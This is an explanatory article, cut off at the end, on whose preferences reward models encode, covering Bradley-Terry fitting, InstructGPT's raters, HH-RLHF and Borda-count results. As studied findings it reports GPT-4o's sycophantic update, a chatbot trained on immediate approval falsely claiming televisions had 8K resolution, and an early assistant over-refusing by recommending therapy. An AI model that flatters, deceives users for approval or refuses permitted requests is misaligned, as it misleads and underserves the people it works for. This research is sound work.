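# Whose preferences reward models encode: pooled human feedback and trade-offs that depend on the setting

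## How human judgments and test results become a reward

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers turn that predictor into an assistant, and much of this work is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt.

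In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score responses nobody has judged. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward automatically, for example by running a test suite or comparing the final answer with a known solution. Recent systems commonly use both methods.

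Either way, training puts very different responses on one scale, which also ranks the qualities that make them good. So it matters whose judgments are in the score, and whether a deployer, the company or person who puts the finished model to a particular use, can change the trade-off the score sets between those qualities. A hospital and a software start-up may want different balances of speed and rigour from the same model.

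### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user says they feel tired all the time and asks what is wrong. The model writes two responses. Response A lists the likely causes, including a couple of serious ones, and suggests seeing a doctor. Response B tells the user to relax and get more sleep. A rater (anyone who judges outputs for training) reads both and picks one, which is called a pairwise comparison. Developers collect these choices because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF.

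To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and a score $r$, it gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows. Read backwards, the formula turns a split among raters into a gap between scores. If 73% of raters prefer A, then

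$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 0.99.$$

The gap is the logarithm of the odds, which here are about 2.7 to 1. A 90% majority would give a gap of 2.2, and a 99% majority 4.6.

A split like this is not unusual. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that its raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That figure is the rate at which two raters agree, not the size of the majority. If raters were split 73 to 27, two drawn at random would agree only about 61% of the time. Preferences on OpenAI's pairs were, on average, more lopsided than in the example but far from unanimous.

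The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises the logistic loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. Suppose 73 raters choose A and 27 choose B. A reward model that puts no gap between the two responses has an average loss of 0.69. One that puts a gap of 3 between them does worse, at 0.86, because it is badly wrong about the 27. The loss bottoms out at 0.58, exactly where the predicted probability is 73% and the gap is 0.99.

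In practice, a dataset typically holds only one judgment of each pair, so the network has to infer how raters would split from choices on similar prompts. Where raters disagree, the resulting reward is a compromise among them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in an idealised setting, this compromise ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule.

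The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons within prompts leave each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this does no harm to the next step of training, because every such version of the score leads to the same best policy.

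### From a score to a trained model

The policy now trains to earn high scores, with a brake. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

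*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The researchers also tried loosening the penalty. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but with more optimisation human ratings fell while the predicted score did not. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

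The objective has an exact solution, which shows what becomes of the 27%:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model favours A by 2.7 to 1, the same odds as among the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favours A by about 21,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but a minority preference that was visible in the data can still nearly disappear from the model's behaviour. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that a flaw in the score that looks minor while the reward model is training can become large once the policy optimises against it.

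Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* rearranges the solution above so that the score becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It still uses the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it treats disagreement in the comparisons the same way.

### Replacing the learned score with a check

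Verifiable rewards change one term. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly published language models, gave RLVR its name and wrote the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A function $v$ replaces the learned score $r$ and returns a fixed amount, $\alpha$, if the response passes a check and zero otherwise. The Tulu team set $\alpha$ to 10. For school mathematics problems, their code extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the known answer. For instructions such as formatting rules, a short program tested whether the response obeyed them. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to this reward, but found that the check alone worked better.

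A check of this kind gives all correct answers the same reward. Under the same exact solution, two passing responses keep the relative probability they had in the starting model, even if one is much clearer or safer. The check also reflects decisions that somebody made beforehand. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or length.

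Recent models tend to combine the two sources. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training on software tasks in which the model edits a code repository and hidden tests then return a pass or a fail. For chat, it uses a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates responses in words before scoring them. *GLM-5* (2026) mixes three kinds of reward. Fixed rules are precise but cover little, conventional reward models are efficient but easier for the policy to exploit, and generative ones resist exploitation better but give noisier scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models. It keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest has the model grade responses under written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. Such a system still uses human judgment, but more of it is in the rubrics and less in thousands of separate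 choices.

### Why a score carries values

In the tired user's case, neither response is better in every respect, so the score also reflects a choice about which qualities matter more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses a similar case to show how three sound principles can conflict: be accurate, refer people to experts, and avoid making a patient anxious. Few raters would reject any of these, but a rater who puts accuracy first will choose a different response from one who puts calm first, and their instructions often don't say which principle should take priority. The fitted gap of 0.99 ranks A's candour above B's reassurance for the tired user's prompt, and the policy then acts on that ranking with every user who asks something similar.

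A good summary is short and also covers the post, and which matters more depends on the reader. In the summarisation project, raters made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward therefore included a trade-off between brevity and coverage that no one had specified, and it favoured longer summaries more than people did.

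Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the difficulty to the method's optimisation tools, which came from control engineering. The objective in that field, such as minimising energy use, is a stable quantity that engineers can write down. Human preferences drift, depend on context and differ between people. Treating them as the same type of reward lets the same mathematics apply, but it leaves open whose values the pooled data express.

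### What a pooled comparison does not record

A typical training record holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything else that affected the judgment but that the reward model never receives.

Combined ratings often omit who the rater was. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this figure as a minimum because these pairs are easier to judge. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of six models, because the differences largely cancelled out in the average. But a reward model trains on individual pairs, so Jha expects it to inherit the disagreement, though the paper did not test this.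 The same analysis was not possible for HelpSteer2, another well-known dataset, because its publishers released combined ratings without rater identities.

A choice between two responses also leaves out preference intensity, which is how much better the rater found the winner. Economists call information about order alone ordinal, and information about amounts cardinal. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare an edit that removes an obvious spelling mistake with one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both edits about the same gap in reward. If one candidate model fixes the medical error, worth 100 units to the developer, and another makes two cosmetic fixes worth 0.2 each, the second wins on two prompts out of three despite being far worse overall. Whitfill and Slocum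 prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always pick the best available model. The theorem concerns a single person's preferences, so the problem would remain even if all raters agreed.

Whitfill and Slocum found that 27% of the prompts they tracked during a run of direct preference optimisation ended with a higher loss than they started with, so training can involve trade-offs between prompts. They then asked raters how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, but it does show that choices alone had not captured how strongly raters preferred a response. Some developers collect graded answers ("much better",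 "slightly better"), but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces them to chosen and rejected before training.

The reason for the choice is also lost, so different trade-offs can fit the same result. Suppose response A is two units more accurate than B but one unit less reassuring. A trade-off weight sets how much each unit counts. Weights of 0.5 for accuracy and about 0 for reassurance produce the gap of 0.99, and so do weights of 2 and about 3. On another prompt, where one response is one unit more accurate but one unit less reassuring, the first pair of weights gives it the higher reward and the second gives it the lower. Many varied comparisons can narrow down the weights if all raters share them. If raters weigh things differently, the data yield a blend of their weights that may not match any one rater's.

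*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that people often attach conditions to what they want. For example, they may consider a behaviour wrong by default but fine on request, or fine only for adults. Two raters who share such a view can still choose opposite responses because they picture different users. Unless the prompt identifies the user, the reward model's training data contains only their conflicting choices.

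## InstructGPT: the judgments of about forty contractors

In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that wrote fluently but often failed to follow instructions, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. About forty contractors supplied the judgments behind this result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes them in enough detail to show whose preferences the reward model learned.

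### Hiring and instructing the raters

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked both against their own answers. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice by judgment, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own answers and a grade of 6, so someone who often disagreed with them was unlikely to become a rater.

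Nineteen raters, fewer than half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%, but each of these groups had only three or four people.

For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts produced a much larger training set. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one rater judge each comparison.

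While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". Doing the same in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which the researchers left to later work. In the evaluation, raters could still favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

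A rater could therefore rank the same two responses one way for training and the other way for evaluation without changing their mind. The reward model learned only the ordering used for training. The researchers recognised that no fixed ordering would suit every use. They wrote that applications differ in their risks, so deployers would probably want to configure what a model refuses.

The researchers also told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and this seems to have affected the model's style. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that the instruction had taught the reward model to favour hedging.

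Raters also did not know where a response would be used. Early in the project they judged whether each output was potentially harmful, but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

### How far the judgments carried beyond the raters

A second group of raters, hired from the same companies without screening, agreed with one another slightly more often than the original, screened raters did (77% of the time against 73%), so screening does not explain the level of agreement. The second group had produced no training data, yet it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is weak evidence of shared values, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and people who disagree about how candid or comforting an answer should be can still agree that it should address the question.

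In a harder test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and used it to predict the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models were right 69.6% of the time about raters they had not been trained on and 72.4% about those they had. The small difference suggests that the models had mostly learned what the raters had in common. But all five groups came from one pool and worked under the same instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people outside that pool.

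Even with familiar raters, the models got more than a quarter of choices wrong. Some errors are unavoidable because one score cannot match both raters when they disagree. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The reward models were at the bottom of that range.

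The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the raters' preferences and also to their own, because they wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They did not claim to have captured human values in general. About 80% of the reward model's training prompts came from customers using OpenAI's API, the service that gives developers access to its models, so customers largely determined which questions the raters saw. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers also noted that a customer's interests can conflict with those of the people who use the customer's product. For example, a company might want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible.

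### What a rater is for

Because several parties shape the data, it is unclear whether a disagreement between raters is an error or information about how people differ. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the answer depends on the rater's role. Under *extension*, raters try to answer as the designers would. Under *evidence*, they tell the designers something the designers don't know, either about facts or about a community's views. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide because they represent the wider population, and their verdict counts even if the designers think it is wrong.

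Each role implies a different reading of the tired user's case, where 73 raters chose the candid response and 27 the reassuring one.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to treat the 73–27 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Treat it as noise; the designers can overrule either side |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Trust the majority, if raters are competent and independent |
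| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the proportions, because they are the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Settle it by a fair rule, which may give a minority extra weight |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and the way OpenAI hired and guided the raters supports this. The researchers wrote the criteria, selected raters whose judgments matched their own, and answered questions about difficult cases. Authority is a poor fit because OpenAI didn't draw the raters at random from the public and could turn candidates away for disagreeing.

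The case for treating the raters' judgments as evidence is better. Coyne points out that asking candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognise makes sense only if they might know something the researchers did not. The researchers also told raters to infer what the user wanted, which is a question about a third person rather than OpenAI's tastes. Coyne allows for a mixed case, in which the designers themselves want raters to track something other than the designers' tastes. InstructGPT's raters probably fit this case best. They extended the researchers' judgment about what matters in a response and also gave evidence about what a particular user wanted.

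Coyne also criticises the instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because it doesn't tell raters whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Raters may choose differently, and the data would then combine judgments based on different standards. The criticism seems fair, although the quoted wording comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, not for the training data.

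The training method did not follow any of the four readings consistently. With one judgment per comparison, the researchers usually could not tell when raters disagreed, let alone resolve the disagreement. The Bradley-Terry fit preserves the proportion of raters on each side, as a survey of community views should, but strong optimisation then almost eliminates the minority's choice. If raters stand in for the designers, eliminating it can work well, provided the raters' departures from the designers' view are random and cancel out. The reward model will learn any departures that most raters share as if the designers had wanted them.

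Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as asking experts about medical accuracy and a representative sample about what counts as offensive. Coyne acknowledges that a developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward, but replies that a single pooled reward already weights them implicitly.

### Ratings that change when the question does not

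All three roles assume that a rating reflects a judgment of some kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that many ratings may not. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Some respondents have no opinion but answer out of politeness, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

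To look for these patterns in training data, Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets of scores on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers paired similar items that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

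They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. All 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so this does not mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also counted trivial content as evidence of a non-attitude, so their finding that inconsistencies on generic content were all non-attitudes follows partly from their definition.

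PluriHarms tested whether a change of wording altered the harm score. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of responses differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and zero to a similar request. But the first prompt was about raising reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, while the second was about maximising power output, which a reader might take for a badly judged engineering question. With only three pairs, the result depends heavily on whether raters also considered the prompts equivalent.

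The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency pushes verdicts towards permissiveness rather than adding neutral noise.

Part of that link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to vary and so looks both consistent and strict, while one who uses the middle of the scale can move in either direction. Removing any raters from a small group will also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the share that would flip if the same number of raters were removed at random. If the less consistent raters really are more permissive, filtering them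 out changes whose values the labels reflect. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Inconsistency can suggest that a rater had no preference, and that is the natural reading of a greeting scored at 10, 50 and 100. In other cases the inference is weak. A person who chooses A over B three times out of four has a mild preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable. Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same, as when someone gives two responses 60 and 40 one day and 90 and 70 the next. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings, so the percentages from PRISM and PluriHarms do not directly apply to it.

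Consistent scores also don't show that raters are measuring the same thing. If one rater always reads "helpful" as informative and another always reads it as comforting, both will pass a repeat test. Developers could still repeat some items to learn which judgments to treat with caution, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a small subset could be enough.

### When users became the raters

InstructGPT's raters had to guess what a stranger wanted. Asking the users seems an obvious improvement, and ChatGPT has long collected their ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI began using those ratings in the rewards for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

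The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), described the new reward. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so user feedback was not necessarily the only cause.

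A new reward can do this even when it is usually right. Suppose the total reward is the main score plus a weight $w$ times the score from user clicks. An honest response leads by one point on the main score, and a flattering one leads by two points on clicks. The flattering response gets the higher total once $w$ exceeds one half, even if the raters behind the main score judge exactly as before. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

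OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it because the other results were good. When the company later withdrew the update, it overruled the users whose approval had counted in the model's favour. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated users' clicks as evidence about quality, not as an authority it had to obey.

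### Approval before and after the outcome

A thumbs-up records how a response seems before the user has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much that timing matters. Their chatbots advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution.

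The researchers could score how well each customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set cost $800 scored 0.8.

One version of the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual scores fell, eventually below zero, which means that on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

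The other version trained on ratings given after the customer had chosen a product and learned something about how the choice turned out. A language model simulated the outcome, which is why the method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. With this training, satisfaction and actual scores both rose, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had the feature.

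The difference lies in whose expectations the rating depends on. If $U(s)$ is the value to the customer of ending up in situation $s$, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big].$$

Here $b$ stands for the customer's beliefs after the conversation and $P$ for the simulator's predictions. A chatbot can raise the first quantity by making the customer too optimistic, but this does not raise the second if the simulator makes its predictions without access to what the chatbot said. The simulator's predictions may still be inaccurate.

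For the main experiments, a language model also played the customers and raters. Liang and colleagues then ran an online study in which people got better outcomes from the chatbot trained on hindsight and were more satisfied with it. The tasks suit the method because it is easy to check whether a television has the feature. Much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, such as encouraging someone's anger, has no outcome that a simulator could check so easily. User feedback now also serves as a reward for coding agents, where a hasty thumbs-up can be corrected when the program fails.

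The experiment also bears on the argument about unstable preferences. A customer who approves of the advice on Monday and condemns it on Friday would fail a consistency test, even though they wanted 8K resolution on both days and only their information had changed.

### Who rates ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI still pays people to judge responses, on a far larger scale. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of responses. Under the guidance, responses should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and should avoid sycophancy and not present ChatGPT as human.

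Above some prompts, these contractors see a summary of what the user has asked about before, which can include where the person lives. InstructGPT's raters lacked this context. The summary might help a rater decide whether candour or reassurance is more useful to the tired user, but it reduces the user's privacy. InstructGPT's customers saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could train on their prompts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells ChatGPT users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after publication.

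The same reporter found in a follow-up, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), that some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. A shared chat room cannot give that many people the close contact with researchers that InstructGPT's forty had. Instead, some contractors review others' work, partly to check for the use of AI, which the rules forbid. Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects whom Cox interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor admitted to this and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such workers, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

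A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. A few raters like this would do limited damage. If one rater in ten chose at random, the 73% majority for the candid response would shrink to 71% and the gap in reward from 0.99 to 0.88. If those raters instead always picked the response they thought was worse, the gap would fall to 0.77. The candid response would still get the higher reward in both cases.

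Errors in ratings copied from a chatbot are harder to average out, because contractors who consult the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Developers such as DeepSeek deliberately have a model grade responses, using rubrics they wrote and can revise. When a contractor secretly uses a model, the dataset records the model's preferences as a person's, and the developer has no rubric to inspect.

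## One reward for helpfulness and harmlessness: the rule hidden in pooled comparisons

InstructGPT's raters weighed helpfulness and harm in a single judgment. In 2022 Anthropic collected separate judgments of each quality and trained one reward model on both. Its public dataset, HH-RLHF, became a standard resource, and developers had used it to train more than 200 models by the time of an outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024). Because the dataset keeps the two kinds of judgment apart, researchers can also pool them without marking which is which and measure what a reward model learns from the mixture.

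### Two instructions, one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn, following one of two sets of instructions. For helpfulness, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Training then treats the less harmful response as the better one.

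The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Early on, about twenty prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time. Raters could also indicate how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. That left about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

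A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A refusal usually loses a helpfulness comparison and wins a harmlessness one, so a model trained on one kind tends to prefer the wrong response in the other. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, especially the larger ones. Bai and colleagues suspected that these models first classified the kind of conversation and then applied the matching standard.

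The prompts make it easy to infer whether the standard is helpfulness or harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness conversations were about subjects like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness ones were about subjects like digital piracy and alcohol. But a model that infers the standard from the prompt can rely on the wrong cues. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmlessness prompts, and Chehbouni and colleagues also found that training on the dataset could make models refuse innocent requests more often for some demographic groups than for others.

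The harmlessness comparisons also gave little information about what a good response would look like. The auditors read about 4,200 of the responses that counted as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained the problem with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Early versions of Anthropic's assistant learned to be overly cautious and would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed the instruction to pick the worse response, which taught the model what to avoid but not how to handle a harmful request well. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

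### What the fitted score ranks by

In Anthropic's data the criterion behind a choice is hidden context if the reward model never receives it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this case together with several others, including differences between raters, passing errors of judgment, and circumstances that only the rater can see. They write $z$ for whatever is hidden and $u(a,z)$ for the value of response $a$ when the hidden context is $z$. The data then reveal only how often one response beats another across all contexts:

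$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties counting as half. For $n$ candidate responses to a prompt, the Borda count of a response is its average success rate,

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} p(a,c),$$

where the comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie. The theorem says that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this number: $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $B(a) > B(b)$.

The proof is short. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often. The pair $a$ and $c$ contributes

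$$-p(a,c)\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) - p(c,a)\log\sigma\big(r(c)-r(a)\big)$$

to the loss. The slope of this expression with respect to $r(a)$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) - p(a,c)$, the predicted success rate minus the actual one. At the minimum these slopes must add up to zero for each response, which gives

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_c p(a,c) = n\,B(a).$$

(The term for $c = a$ adds one half to each side.) The left-hand side is $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ is the same increasing function for every response. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

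This argument assumes that unlimited data gives the exact success rates and that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons and scores every response with the same network, so it follows the rule only approximately. The argument also requires the best-fitting scores to be finite, which they aren't if one response always wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle that case by adding a small penalty on large scores, and the theorem still holds. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

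### The grant that most students don't need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some of its responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In their example 80% of users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose that each of these students loses 1 unit of benefit when the response covers the grant, and that each of the other 20% gains 10. The average benefit of mentioning it is

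$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1.2.$$

If all the students choose the response that is better for them, the grant response wins 20% of comparisons. The fitted difference in score is

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx -1.39,$$

so the reward model ranks it below the alternative. If the low-income students gained 10,000 units each, the average benefit would be almost 2,000, and the fitted difference would still be −1.39. With the same even start and strong optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$) as in the tired user's case, the ideal trained policy would leave the grant out about a million times for each time it mentioned it.

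Real people are less decisive, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes that someone with a mild preference will often choose the response they like less. If the students chose this way, the high-income students would pick the grant response 27% of the time. Its overall share would rise to 42%, and the difference would shrink to −0.34. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how strong preferences are, but the responses would still be ranked in the wrong order, and a gain of 10,000 would still look the same as a gain of 10.

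The fitted ranking can match the ranking by average benefit. Each person's benefit from a response is the average for that response plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, provided that distribution is reasonably well behaved (a normal distribution qualifies). Raters who have the same values but make random mistakes come close to meeting these conditions. The students don't meet them, because their deviations are +8.8 and −2.2 for the grant response and zero for the alternative.

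A developer cannot check this condition from the comparisons. In one population, half the people might gain 3 from a response and half lose 1, while in another, half might gain 1 and half lose 3. The average effect is +1 in the first and −1 in the second, yet both produce a 50–50 split. Any method that uses only the choices must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one. Whitfill and Slocum found a similar limit for a single person's preferences across prompts, but here it arises on one prompt because people differ.

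More informative questions can help. If students rated the benefit of each response in comparable units, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average of +1.2. Halpern and colleagues describe other results in which two comparisons from each person, or a choice of the best of three responses, reveal far more about how preferences vary, but only under assumptions about the structure of those preferences. However, a reward that follows averages gives the most weight to whoever reports the most extreme stakes, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

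### Borda count as a way of voting

The grant loses because most students vote against it, so the Borda count and majority rule agree in this case. They can differ when there are more than two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three, described here as a distinctive answer, a solid one and a plain one.

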